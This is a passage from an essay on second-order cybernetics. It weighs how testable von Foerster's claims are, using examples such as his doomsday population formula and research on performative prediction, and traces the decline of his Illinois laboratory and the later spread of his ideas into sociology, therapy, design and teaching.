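at room temperature, enough to lift an adult about five metres. Someone who has no means of telling the gases apart gets nothing, and can correctly treat the mixing as no change at all. The physicist Edwin Jaynes set out this argument in 1992, and it supports von Foerster. It also shows what would refute him here, namely a person without any such means who lifted the weight anyway. But the two observers will agree about which of them lifted it.

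Von Foerster's conclusion about order in general went further, and the invariance theorem does count against it. The million numbers in alphabetical order have a short description in any reasonable language.

The responsibility claim concerns a choice about how to live, so no observation can count against it. But people have attached predictions to it. In a table of the consequences of each kind of cybernetics in *Expanding Science and Advancing Reflexive Government* (2018), Umpleby writes that people who accept constructivism "will be more tolerant". A researcher could test this by randomly assigning students to a course on constructivism or on something else, then comparing how they treat people who disagree with them. The result isn't obvious, because a philosophical view may not change how people behave. In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler reported that students cheated more after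 reading a passage that denied free will, but larger studies have mostly failed to find the effect.

### Pribram's surprise

It is hardest to say what would count against the construction claim, that objects are products of the observer's own activity. The most obvious candidate is a surprising result, but von Foerster ruled that out when he joked that Karl Pribram invented even the surprises in his laboratory. If Pribram invents both the results he expects and those he doesn't, neither kind is evidence for the claim.

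Von Foerster didn't stop at the joke, though. He went on to a story from the books of Carlos Castaneda, in which a teacher called Don Juan keeps pointing at things in the Mexican chaparral and his pupil keeps failing to see them. Don Juan decides that the pupil can see only what he can explain, and tells him to forget about explanations. Von Foerster told Pribram that he had been surprised because he had let go of his explanations, and could therefore see. (Many anthropologists have since concluded that Castaneda made Don Juan up, which gives the example an unintended twist.)

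This answer is better than the joke, but different from it. If Pribram saw something that his explanations had hidden from him, he didn't invent it. Von Foerster seems to have wanted scientists to stay open to surprise. That is good advice, but a claim that every surprise comes from the scientist makes it hard to understand.

Two weaker versions of the claim leave more room for testing. The first is that what people perceive depends on what they expect and do. An experimenter could tell half the listeners to the "cogitate" tape that they will hear words about farming, then count the farm words each half reports. Equal numbers would count against the claim. The second is von Glasersfeld's view that knowledge fits experience but no one can show that it matches the world. He can describe Pribram's surprise as a failure of fit, so individual theories remain testable for him. But he can't test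 his general claim that a theory's success never shows us what the world itself is like.

### Two theories that took risks

Von Foerster's earlier work was easier to refute. In 1948 he published a short book in Vienna about memory, which started from the experiments of the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. Ebbinghaus had learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them later. He saved about 58 per cent after twenty minutes, 44 per cent after an hour, 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month.

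Von Foerster proposed that large molecules store our memories and decay at a constant rate, as radioactive atoms do. Decay alone doesn't fit the figures, because a memory that falls to 44 per cent in an hour would, at the same rate, be down to about three parts in a billion after a day. He therefore added that recalling something stores it afresh. The theory now had a rate of forgetting and a rate of renewal, and it had to reproduce a curve that someone else had measured sixty years earlier. It was also a claim about chemistry, since the molecules had to last for the right length of time.

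According to *A Brief History of the BCL*, a history of von Foerster's Illinois laboratory, the book met with lukewarm approval in Vienna, even from psychologists, though it interested the physicist Erwin Schrödinger. Warren McCulloch invited von Foerster to the Macy conference because he hoped the book's quantum mechanics would help with his own research problems.

Ebbinghaus's curve has held up well. Jaap Murre and Joeri Dros repeated his experiment in 2015 with one subject, who spent 70 hours on the lists, and got a similar result. Von Foerster's idea that molecules store memories has held up less well, since neuroscientists now attribute lasting memories mainly to changes in the connections between nerve cells. They could test his idea only because he had specified where memories are stored.

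His other risky theory was about population. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, began with the usual assumption that births and deaths are both proportional to the number of people N, so that

dN/dt = a₀N.

This gives exponential growth, which is fast but never reaches infinity. They argued that people are different from other species because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may grow faster per head, where a larger population of deer would run out of grass. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, gives their modified law as

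dN/dt = a₀N^(1+k),

with k close to 1. If k is exactly 1, the solution is N = 1/(a₀(t₀ − t)), which doubles whenever the time left until t₀ halves, and becomes infinite at t₀. Fitting the law to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The date 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, a Friday and von Foerster's 115th birthday. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) quotes the paper's most famous lines: "Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve. They will be squeezed to death."

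The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates, in billions of people at the start of each year.

| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For thirty years there were more people than the doomsday formula predicted. Writers disagree about when this ended. IBTimes UK puts it around 1993, Willms finds the population still ahead of the formula in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* describes the world as avoiding doomsday around 2000. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because on the UN estimates the population fell below the prediction in about 1994, and the gap took a few more years to become obvious.

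Someone who watched the growth rate would have seen the trouble much sooner. The formula implies growth of 0.99/(2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.5 per cent in 1960, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 2.7 per cent in 1990. Actual growth was about 1.8 per cent a year throughout the 1980s. The biologist Joel Cohen, whom UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites, dates the peak in the growth rate to the early 1960s, almost as soon as the paper was out. (The same report calls the model exponential, which it wasn't. An exponential curve has no doomsday.)

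The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Geekweek's *Data końca świata 2026. Czy prognoza fizyka była błędna?* (2026) reports the UN's projection that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in 2084 and then fall.

The paper's subtitle included a condition, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". The three authors also replied to their critics in 1962 with an article that distinguished projections from forecasts. A conditional statement isn't strictly false when its condition fails, but the formula was definite enough for other people to check. The checks listed on Umpleby's website include one by James Serrin in 1975 and one by Umpleby himself in 1987, titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The idea that growth would keep following the old law could therefore be tested, and it turned out to be wrong.

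Nobody can draw up a similar table for the 1976 eigenbehaviours paper, because von Foerster never specified the operator. The comparison is a little unfair, since counting people is easier than measuring how a child comes to see a ball. Still, his early theories show that he knew how to make an idea refutable, and he didn't do this for his ideas about observers.

### Does the observer add a dimension to science?

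Stuart Umpleby, who checked the population formula, is also the most persistent defender of second-order cybernetics as a science. In *Second-Order Cybernetics as a Fundamental Revolution in Science* (2016), he claims that it offers a new foundation for research in the social sciences, management and other fields. His argument goes back to a question that arose in the American Society for Cybernetics. Its members began promoting second-order cybernetics as a scientific revolution in the 1970s, and after some years of tutorials they wondered how they would know when the revolution had succeeded. The historian Thomas Kuhn's answer was that a revolution ends when the younger generation adopts the new view, but they wanted a more definite sign.

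Umpleby found one in the correspondence principle of the physicist Niels Bohr, which requires a new theory to reduce to the old one in the cases where the old one is known to work. From the philosopher Władysław Krajewski he took a further requirement, that the new theory should add a dimension that people had overlooked or thought insignificant. One of his examples is the size of molecules. The simple gas law for one mole is PV = RT, and a better law subtracts the volume b that the molecules take up:

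P(V − b) = RT.

(A fuller version also allows for the attraction between molecules.) For a mole of nitrogen, b is about 0.04 litres. At room temperature and ordinary pressure the mole fills about 24 litres, so b hardly matters. If you compress the gas into half a litre, b is 8 per cent of the volume. Setting b to zero gives back the simple law, and the evidence for the simple law also supports the better one.

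Umpleby wants to add attention to the observer as a new dimension of science. Physics, where the observer's background and theories usually make no difference to the object, would become a special case of a larger science that includes people with purposes. Researchers could then do many experiments that the old science left out.

This defence is attractive because it would allow more testing, but it has the same gap as Glanville's comparison with Newton and Einstein. Anyone can measure b, but there is no comparable way to measure how much difference the observer makes in a given case.

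Researchers have done this for some of the additions Umpleby proposes. He wants science to take account of the scientist's own history, culture and politics. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported a study in which they gave 73 teams the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The answers ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. So it matters who does the analysis, as a second-order cybernetician would expect. But measures of the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs explained very little of the variation, which is evidence against the idea that we can understand a result by knowing its author's background.

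He also says that social theories change the societies they describe, and mentions Smith, Marx, Keynes and Friedman. This is hard to test with Marx, because there is no comparable history without his theory. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied a smaller case in 2003. When an options exchange opened in Chicago in 1973, prices often differed by 30 or 40 per cent from those given by a new formula from Fischer Black and Myron Scholes. Traders began to carry sheets of prices worked out from the formula, and within a few years the differences were down to a few per cent. After the crash of 1987 the fit got worse again. The traders may have made the formula more accurate by using it. Cheaper trading could also have brought prices into line, but the two explanations imply different results in markets where traders didn't have the sheets.

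### Is an epistemology the sort of thing one tests?

A different defence is that second-order cybernetics is a theory of knowledge, so testing it would be a category mistake. Glanville says it proposes an epistemology in which the aim of objectivity is "either abandoned/passed over" or reconsidered. Umpleby's version is more ambitious. He draws a triangle with the world, the observer and the description at its corners. Realists focus on the side between world and description, constructivists on the side between observer and description, and pragmatists on the side between observer and world. He calls second-order cybernetics a theory of epistemologies, and no longer a competitor of realism, because it covers the whole triangle.

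Nobody can test realism by experiment either. Two people may agree about every reading on every instrument, yet one may still think that the readings match an independent world while the other thinks only that they fit. On this point, second-order cybernetics is no less testable than the realism it set out to replace.

But if, as this defence implies, no experiment can count against the epistemology, then none can count in its favour either. Umpleby, Medvedeva and Lepskiy (2019), in *Recent Developments in Cybernetics, from Cognition to Social Systems*, report that McCulloch, Maturana, von Foerster and others asked how the brain works and concluded that "observations independent of observers are not physically possible". This conclusion did not require experiments on frogs. An observation needs an observer by definition, so no laboratory result could have contradicted the conclusion.

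Von Foerster had another reason for not worrying about predictions. In his 1979 address he said that people sometimes give up a flawless theory, as Copernicus did when he put the sun at the centre while the earth-centred system was at its most accurate. This is a good reply to anyone who demands immediate results, but the two systems did differ in ways that people could later observe. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon, which the earth-centred system ruled out. Second-order cybernetics is now about fifty years old, and it would help its case if someone could name an observation that would similarly distinguish it from a rival theory.

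Glanville comes closest to an answer when he complains that an experimenter adjusts the equipment until it behaves as he wants, then stops, and leaves all this out of the published paper, as if everything had just happened. In 2011 Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn calculated how often one such habit can produce false positives. Suppose a psychologist compares two groups that don't really differ. She tests ten people in each and checks for a significant difference. If there is none, she adds one person to each group and checks again, continuing until she finds a difference or reaches fifty people per group. A single check would give a false positive 5 per cent of the time, but checking repeatedly raises the rate to about 22 per cent.

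Glanville was right that leaving the experimenter out can distort the results. Psychologists responded to this distortion by asking researchers to register their plans, including when they will stop collecting data, before they begin. This puts the experimenter into the description for the sake of objectivity, an ideal Glanville thought should be abandoned or rethought.

### What the critics say

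In *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) criticize the second-order movement from within the field. They accept that models depend on the people who make them, and they think cybernetics as a whole has absorbed the point, but they argue that the movement's "sometimes ideological fervor" may have taken it too far. Because its members stressed that the interactions between system and observer are irreducibly complex and that modelling is subjective, many of them gave up mathematics and wrote philosophical or literary essays. Heylighen and Joslyn add that some people consider the fascination with observers who observe observers a dangerous detachment from concrete phenomena.

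They find it ironic that an economist, Brian Arthur, made one of the most elegant simulations of the idea that models affect the system they model. In his best-known work of this kind, from 1994, a hundred people decide each week whether to go to a bar, which is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. Each has a few rules for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week", and follows whichever rule has worked best so far. No forecast can be right if everyone shares it, because if they all expect an empty bar they will all go. Attendance in the simulation never settled, but averaged about 60.

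Umpleby and colleagues cite the economist Vernon Smith, who won a Nobel prize in 2002 for laboratory experiments on markets, as evidence that putting people into models of social systems is becoming standard. Smith gave each buyer and seller a private value for an imaginary good, which let him calculate the price that standard theory predicted and check whether they reached it. His subjects had purposes and reflected on what others were doing, but he could still test the theory.

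Berrisford thinks the trouble begins with the word "system". He follows Ashby in holding that a group of people is a system only to the extent that it behaves according to a testable description. A heater that switches on and off changes its state under fixed rules, whereas a company that rewrites its procedures changes the rules themselves. Berrisford says that second-order thinkers confuse these two kinds of change. He argues that if everything about a group can change at any time, we learn nothing by calling it a system, because the word was meant to describe regular behaviour.

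This is a sound objection to some loose talk about organisations, but a regularity only has to last long enough for someone to test it. A company's rules may hold for a year, and people's reactions to a published forecast may stay stable throughout an election campaign.

### Forecasts that change their own outcomes

Forecasting is the best place to see whether including the observer prevents testing, because a published forecast is an observer's description that acts on what it describes. Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of households that will join a new recycling scheme, and people are readier to join if they expect others to. If the newspaper publishes the forecast p, the share that joins is

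f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

If a forecast of p leads to an outcome of 0.3 + 0.5p, then a forecast of 0.4 leads to 0.5 and a forecast of 0.8 leads to 0.7, so both are wrong. The forecast that comes true solves p = 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6. This is a fixed point, like von Foerster's eigenvalues. A forecaster who starts with 0.4 and always publishes the last result as the next forecast will get 0.5, 0.55, 0.575 and so on towards 0.6.

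If the newspaper publishes 0.6 and 60 per cent join, we can't tell whether the forecast had any effect, since 60 per cent might have joined anyway. To find out, someone has to vary p. Give 0.4 to one group of towns and 0.8 to a similar group, and look at 1,000 households in each. The shares should be about 0.5 and 0.7, and the slope is (0.7 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5. With samples of this size the estimate would be accurate to about 0.1 either way, if the towns are alike and households decide separately. A slope of zero would mean that publishing the forecast made no difference, and we would be back in the first-order case. So the slope does for the forecaster what b does for the size of molecules. (It would be wrong to publish figures that the newspaper knows are false. It could instead publish honest polls that happen to differ, or publish in some towns and not others.)

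Economists were arguing about forecasts that people react to well before anyone spoke of second-order cybernetics. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern held that reliable economic forecasts were impossible in principle, partly because people would react to them. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it. Herbert Simon made a similar argument that year about elections, where a poll can draw voters to the leader or to the underdog.

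Their argument requires only that f be continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the result. Since p and f(p) are both shares between 0 and 1, f(0) can't be below 0 and f(1) can't be above 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or above when p is 0, and zero or below when p is 1, so it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer gives the same conclusion for several quantities at once. The argument shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to know how people react to find it.

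If people's response to a forecast does jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose 70 per cent of volunteers turn up to clean a beach when the forecast turnout is below 50 per cent, and 40 per cent turn up when it is 50 per cent or more. Every forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, and every other forecast is too high. The same problem arises in Arthur's bar when the only possible forecasts are "crowded" and "not crowded".

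Simon's subject has since had a good natural test. Until a reform in 2005, people in some French overseas territories voted after the media had announced the mainland result. Rebecca Morton and colleagues compared elections before and after the reform. The comparison could have shown no effect on turnout or vote choice, but they reported in 2015 that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the winner.

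In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought these questions into machine learning under the name "performative prediction". For example, a bank that predicts who will default also uses its predictions to set interest rates, which changes who defaults. Perdomo and his colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining a model on the data it has produced will converge if people's reactions are weak enough compared with how sharply the model's errors are penalised. In the recycling example, with squared errors, this condition means that the slope is between −1 and 1.

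They also distinguished a stable prediction, which is the best one for the data it brings about, from an optimal one, which leads to the smallest errors overall. The two differ in the recycling example. Suppose the newspaper's penalty for each household is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the household joins and 0 if it doesn't. At the stable forecast of 0.6, the average penalty is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the newspaper publishes 1, 80 per cent of households join and add no penalty, while the other 20 per cent add 1 each, so the average is only 0.2. A newspaper that cared only about its score would therefore publish a forecast it knew to be false, because doing so makes its readers easier to predict.

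Later work has measured such effects outside textbooks. For about a decade Wisconsin has used a computer system to flag pupils at risk of dropping out. Perdomo, Tolani Britton, Hardt and Rediet Abebe compared pupils just above and just below the threshold for a warning. They reported in 2023 that the predictions were accurate but that they found no evidence that the warnings raised graduation rates. In 2024 Mendler-Dünner and colleagues described a browser extension that rearranged search results at random to measure how far a search engine can steer people's clicks.

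In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Perdomo proved that accurate prediction is always possible without too much computation, however the predictions influence the outcomes. Accuracy here means that a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the predictions from the true frequencies. The beach example shows roughly how this can work without continuity. If the forecaster chooses at random, announcing 0.49 a third of the time and 0.51 the rest, the average turnout is 0.7/3 + 0.4 × 2/3 = 0.5. That is about the same as the average forecast, although every single forecast is well off.

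Perdomo also showed that accurate predictions are often undesirable. If a forecast of 0.2 discourages people so that only 20 per cent join a scheme, and a forecast of 0.8 encourages them so that 80 per cent do, then both forecasts are correct, and accuracy can't help the newspaper choose between them. Von Foerster's point about responsibility applies more exactly here than to the origin of the universe, because the observer decides which description will be true.

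People would probably learn about the experiment and stop trusting forecasts, and the slope might fall from 0.5 to 0.2. But someone could measure it again, and even predict how fast it would fall. These models leave out the forecaster's own reasoning. They represent the newspaper only as the number it publishes, so they deal with the participation claim and not with self-application.

### A verdict on each claim

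| Claim | What could count against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Varying the observation or forecast makes no difference | Testable case by case; true of many social cases, false of all observation |
| Self-application | Nothing, since it follows from "complete" | A rule of consistency; it becomes testable when a particular theory is applied to its author |
| Relativity | Observers with different languages or instruments find the same value | Testable property by property; true of entropy and short texts, false of order in general |
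| Construction | For the narrow version, expectations and actions make no difference to what people perceive; for the broad version, nothing | The narrow version is testable and well supported; the broad one is untestable |
| Responsibility | Nothing, since it is a choice | Not a factual claim; its supposed effects on people's behaviour are testable |

The turn therefore did make cybernetics less testable, though only partly because of its subject matter. Theories about observers can't all be as open to refutation as a formula for world population, and a rule of consistency or a principle of conduct is no worse because experiments can't test it. The avoidable loss of testability came from the broad construction claim, and from a habit of stating the participation claim for everything at once when the interesting question is how large the effect is in each case. In 1954, Simon, Grunberg and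 Modigliani had already shown how to ask that question, fourteen years before "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" was published.

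## Did the turn contribute to the decline of cybernetics?

If the turn made cybernetics less testable, it could have driven scientists out of the field. Cybernetics lost researchers, money and university posts, but much of this happened before von Foerster distinguished the two orders in 1974.

| Years | The field | The turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | The Macy conferences end | |
| 1967–68 | Mead says the early movement "fragmented" | Von Foerster publishes her speech as "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" |
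| 1969–70 | The Air Force office that paid for much of von Foerster's laboratory closes, and Congress restricts military research money | Maturana and von Foerster present theories of the observer |
| 1974 | Von Foerster prepares to retire | He names the two orders |
| Late 1970s | The American Society for Cybernetics holds no meetings | His best-known statement of the distinction appears |
| 1987 and after | The society shrinks to about 100 members | Its members choose to concentrate on second-order cybernetics |

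The split between cybernetics and artificial intelligence is harder to date. Umpleby (2008), in *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*, places it at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth, where people who wanted to understand the brain split from people who wanted to write useful programs. But Asaro, in *Heinz von Foerster and the Bio-Computing Movements of the 1960s*, reports that the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy and Herbert Simon attended the first conference on self-organising systems in 1959, together with McCulloch, Pask and von Foerster. He thinks AI had firmly set itself apart by the end of the 1960s, partly because of struggles over funding. Pangaro (2003), in *The Past-Future of Cybernetics*, recalls that cybernetics was still "in the air" when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s, although its "fall from grace" was long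 past.

Engineers had better prospects in other fields. Wiener's work on control became part of electrical engineering, and work on computation became computer science, which had its own departments, degrees and jobs. Cybernetics had few of these. Umpleby says that the few university programmes in cybernetics usually closed when their founders retired or died, and that the field's members had never agreed on fundamentals.

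### What the laboratory built

Von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory opened on 1 January 1958 as part of the electrical engineering department at Illinois. The university paid only a fraction of its costs, and research grants paid even the secretary's salary. *A Brief History of the BCL* lists 25 grants up to 1974. The armed forces gave 17 of them, including 15 from the Air Force. Others came from civilian agencies, including one for research on white blood cells.

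In the early years the laboratory used this money to build machines. Paul Weston's numa-rete counted the objects placed on a panel of photocells, whatever their shape. The cells all worked at once, so the machine didn't have to scan the panel. Weston and von Foerster demonstrated it on national television. Murray Babcock built an "artificial ear" that analysed sound with many filters in parallel. He also built an automaton whose artificial nerve cells were joined by paths that carried signals better with use. The automaton's response depended on its past inputs, so it was a physical non-trivial machine.

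None of this produced anything the military used, but the laboratory's publications came from just over a hundred authors, who averaged six works each. The historian Albert Müller estimated that the early publications were more often of immediate practical use than the later ones.

By then the laboratory had also become a refuge for students who wanted something other than an ordinary education. In 1968 a group of them asked von Foerster for a course on heuristics, the study of how people and machines find and solve problems, and 70 enrolled. They finished it by producing *The Whole University Catalog*, an irreverent guide to the campus. A state senator investigating student unrest called it "dirty, filthy material" and summoned von Foerster to testify. According to *Of Phantom Limbs and Foreign Bodies* (Open Humanities Press, 2013), von Foerster later said that only tenure had saved his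 job.

### Why the money stopped

Most histories blame the decline on the Mansfield Amendment, which Congress passed in late 1969. Its sponsors opposed the Vietnam War and wanted to reduce the military's presence on campuses. The amendment barred the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Studies of cognition and many-valued logic were unlikely to qualify.

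The dates of the laboratory's grants suggest that the trouble started before the amendment. The laboratory had seven grants running in April 1968, three at the end of 1969, one at the end of 1970 and none at the end of 1972. Six of the original seven had expired before the amendment passed, and only two new ones had begun. The list does not give amounts, so the money may not have fallen in proportion to the number of grants. The amendment did not end Air Force support at once, since a new two-year grant began in October 1970. Congress also relaxed the amendment's wording that year.

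In *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, Müller puts more weight on a change of staff. Harold Wooster and Rowena Swanson, two civilians at the Air Force's research office who had supported much of this work, lost their posts around the end of 1969, and their directorate closed. They had just told Ernst von Glasersfeld, then at the University of Georgia, that his contract would be renewed with more money. On 6 January 1970 he received a telegram saying there had been no money since December.

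Von Foerster spent the next four years looking for another sponsor. In July 1970 he wrote to the philosopher Gotthard Günther, a colleague at the laboratory, that he was in Washington nearly every other week, and that old sources of funding there were closing while new ones stayed open only briefly. By August 1972 he was paying the laboratory's one remaining assistant with his own money.

Von Foerster's largest attempt was a proposal to the National Science Foundation in February 1972, for $917,841 over four years. He and his colleagues wanted to put computer terminals where people spent their daily lives. Someone would type a question in ordinary English and receive either an answer or another question that would lead towards one, and the system would add the question to its store of knowledge. Von Foerster later rated the chances of success as extremely good. Some reviewers doubted the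 system could be built, and it did not become possible for about fifty years.

Among the other reviewers, one suggested a different programming language, and another doubted that research on the nature of cognition would be of much use to society. A third, who seemed to know the work of Terry Winograd and Seymour Papert at MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction". The foundation turned it down.

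Hutchinson, in *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world*, says that cybernetics was dissolving anyway as money moved into AI, computer science and robotics. AI laboratories were much better funded. In 1963 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency gave MIT about $2.2 million for Project MAC, a computing programme that included Minsky's AI group, whereas in 1970 von Foerster was asking the Air Force for $69,875 a year. The Mansfield Amendment applied to MIT too, but its AI researchers had a large sponsor and programs they could demonstrate, such as Winograd's, which moved simulated blocks in response to typed English.

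Müller concludes that the laboratory's decline was "due to a lack of funding only". That is accurate, but it doesn't explain why other groups found new sponsors and von Foerster didn't. In the summer of 1974 he told the head of his department that he wanted to retire. According to his wife Mai, the head gave an audible sigh of relief. The laboratory closed in stages, so histories date its end to 1974, 1975 or 1976. Mai wrote in 1975 that von Foerster was like an amputee with phantom pain, still trying to answer hundreds of requests without a laboratory to help him.

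### Did the turn drive scientists away?

The best evidence that the turn contributed to the decline comes from the American Society for Cybernetics. At a conference in St. Gallen in 1987, its members decided to concentrate almost exclusively on second-order cybernetics. Umpleby says this reduced membership to about 100, from a level usually below 400. As a former president, he was well placed to know, but he wanted the movement to turn to social questions, which gave him a reason to think the decision was a mistake. He doesn't give yearly figures or say why people left.

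The society was also small and troubled before 1987. A Washington lunch club with members from the Central Intelligence Agency, IBM and the Atomic Energy Commission founded it at a time when some officials feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union. In the early 1970s the society lost control of its journal in a dispute with the publisher, who went on publishing mostly engineering articles while the society's interests moved towards biology and social science. Later in the decade a quarrel among the officers produced a rival association. So the choice of 1987 may have driven away most of the society's members, but most of the engineers had already left by then.

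The evidence is more mixed for the laboratory. Hutchinson says von Foerster struggled to convince his Pentagon sponsors of the value of work on natural language, and struggled even more over the ventures into philosophy and experimental teaching. After the Chilean coup of September 1973, von Foerster tried to find Maturana a post in the United States. Mai reported that universities talked grandly about helping refugees, then said that Maturana had done nothing but philosophise for years and that they had no use for philosophers. Von Foerster eventually found him two half-time jobs, but Maturana decided to stay in Chile.

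But von Foerster's failed proposals from 1970 to 1972 were mostly for databases, computer memory and programs that could handle ordinary language. None of the reviewers' comments that Müller quotes mentions observers or self-reference. The one late proposal that was openly about second-order cybernetics succeeded. In 1973 von Foerster asked the POINT foundation, which Stewart Brand had set up with profits from the *Whole Earth Catalog*, for $16,000 to produce the book *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*. That was less than two per cent of the amount he had requested from the National Science Foundation.

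### Was the turn a response to a field breaking up?

Mead complained of fragmentation in the same speech that gave the movement its name, which suggests that the turn was an attempt to repair the field. It may have succeeded for those who stayed, since the tutorials they taught in the 1980s gave them a common purpose.

It is less clear that anyone developed the theory for this reason. Maturana became interested in the observer through his work on frogs and pigeons and his students' questions about life, and von Foerster's interest went back to his early work in physics. The letters Müller publishes often mention worries about money, but they don't describe the theory as a solution.

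The breakup could have shifted the field toward the study of observers even if nobody's interests changed. Suppose that 1,000 people call themselves cyberneticians and 100 of them are mainly interested in observers. If 850 of the others move to computer science and engineering departments, the 100 go from a tenth of the field to two thirds. From outside, cybernetics would look as if it had turned to philosophy, because most of the people who weren't interested in philosophy had left.

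That fits the third explanation, that lost funding and the departure of the engineers led to both the decline and the turn's prominence. Two rough comparisons support it. *Technological Innovations* quotes a history that names MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics as the other American home of cybernetics in the 1950s. Wiener died in 1964 and McCulloch in 1969, and cybernetics faded there too, although the laboratory never adopted von Foerster's programme. In the Soviet Union, the government paid generously for cybernetics and nothing like the American turn took over the field, but computer scientists still came to prefer the name "informatics" in the 1980s. Both places also differed from the American case in many other ways.

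The engineers' departure and the loss of military money most likely caused most of the decline, and the turn later narrowed what remained of the field. The turn may also have made von Foerster's laboratory harder to fund, but the surviving evidence for that is a handful of letters and excerpts from reviews, mostly from his family, friends and admirers. The National Science Foundation's full reviews would help settle the question. Finding out whether the people who left the society were scientists and engineers would require membership lists from before and after 1987 that give each member's profession.

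### Luhmann's society without people

After he retired to California, von Foerster found a new audience, and his ideas spread furthest in fields with little connection to engineering. The most ambitious use was in sociology, where Niklas Luhmann argued in his 1984 book *Social Systems* that society consists of communications, not people. On his account, a communication occurs only when someone understands it as one, and each communication makes further ones possible. A payment lets the recipient pay someone else, and a verdict becomes a precedent for later verdicts. Luhmann called social systems autopoietic because they produce their own elements from their own elements, and he considered people part of these systems' surroundings.

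In Luhmann's account of law, a court can't adopt a newspaper's report that a man is guilty as its verdict. It has to admit the report as evidence under its own rules or ignore it. The court responds to outside events, but only legal decisions determine what counts as a legal decision. Luhmann could use this idea to explain why governments find it hard to steer other parts of society directly.

Varela had rejected calling social systems autopoietic before Luhmann's book appeared. The management theorist Stafford Beer and others were describing firms and societies this way, and in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) Varela called this a category mistake that confused autopoiesis with autonomy. A letter doesn't produce its reply the way a cell produces its membrane, because someone has to write the reply, and a conversation has no membrane. Varela proposed keeping "autopoiesis" for systems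 that actually produce their components and have a physical boundary, and using the broader idea of closure for the rest.

Luhmann could answer that people are to communication what water is to a cell, something it depends on but doesn't make. The comparison is weak, because a cell makes the enzymes that do its work, while the law doesn't make the judges' brains. Varela's concept of operational closure is enough to describe the example of the court, where legal decisions depend on and produce one another. Calling this autopoiesis also suggests that a legal system is like a living thing, which Luhmann denied. Maturana had a different complaint, that a theory of society should not leave out human beings.

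### Therapists, designers, managers and teachers

Family therapists adopted the ideas through Gregory Bateson's circle at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto, where von Foerster lectured regularly. Earlier therapists there had treated a family as a system regulated by feedback. If a couple stopped quarrelling whenever their son misbehaved, his misbehaviour might be keeping the peace. The therapist worked out the pattern from outside and tried to interrupt it. Therapists who accepted second-order cybernetics saw themselves as part of the pattern and their diagnosis as one description among several.

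In the 1980s the Norwegian psychiatrist Tom Andersen turned this into a technique. Colleagues usually watched a session from behind a one-way mirror, as von Foerster had when he turned off the sound. Andersen's team reversed the light and sound, so that the family could watch the colleagues discuss them and then comment on what they had heard. Researchers could test this change by comparing families who hear the discussion with families who don't. Many randomised trials have found that systemic therapy in general helps with a range of problems, and German public health insurance has covered it for adults since 2020. But the trials mostly test whole courses of treatment, so they don't show how much the second-order part contributes.

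Designers had less to change, because they already worked in a loop. An architect draws a line, sees something in the drawing that she hadn't intended, and draws the next line in response. For this reason Glanville, who had trained as an architect, regarded design and second-order cybernetics as closely related. Klaus Krippendorff, who came from the Ulm School of Design in Germany, also had a personal link to the field. He recalls in *Recollections of Heinz von Foerster, a Rhetorical Genius* (2003) that von Foerster greeted him like an old friend and suggested he come to Illinois to study with Ashby. Designers have mainly used the theory to describe and defend what they do, so it matters less to them that it makes few predictions.

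In management, the vocabulary of second-order cybernetics spread further than the idea behind it. German-speaking management theorists took up systems thinking and cybernetics in the 1970s and 1980s, and some wanted to call it a new paradigm. Winter and Thurm (2005), in *Second‐order cybernetics! In systemic management thinking?*, find a fundamental difference between von Foerster's ideas and this version of them. For von Foerster, a manager is part of what she manages. If she surveys her staff about morale, they learn something about her from the survey. A consultant who draws the firm as a set of feedback loops and leaves himself out is still doing first-order cybernetics, even if he calls it second-order.

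Von Glasersfeld took radical constructivism into mathematics teaching, where it led to some careful research. In the early 1980s he and Leslie Steffe studied how young children count. They hid part of a row of counters under a cloth and asked how many there were altogether. Some children counted only the counters they could see. Others pointed at the cloth and counted imagined counters, and older ones counted on from the number they had been told was hidden. The researchers concluded that "five" meant something different to each of these children, so a teacher needs to find out what a child is counting before correcting the answer.

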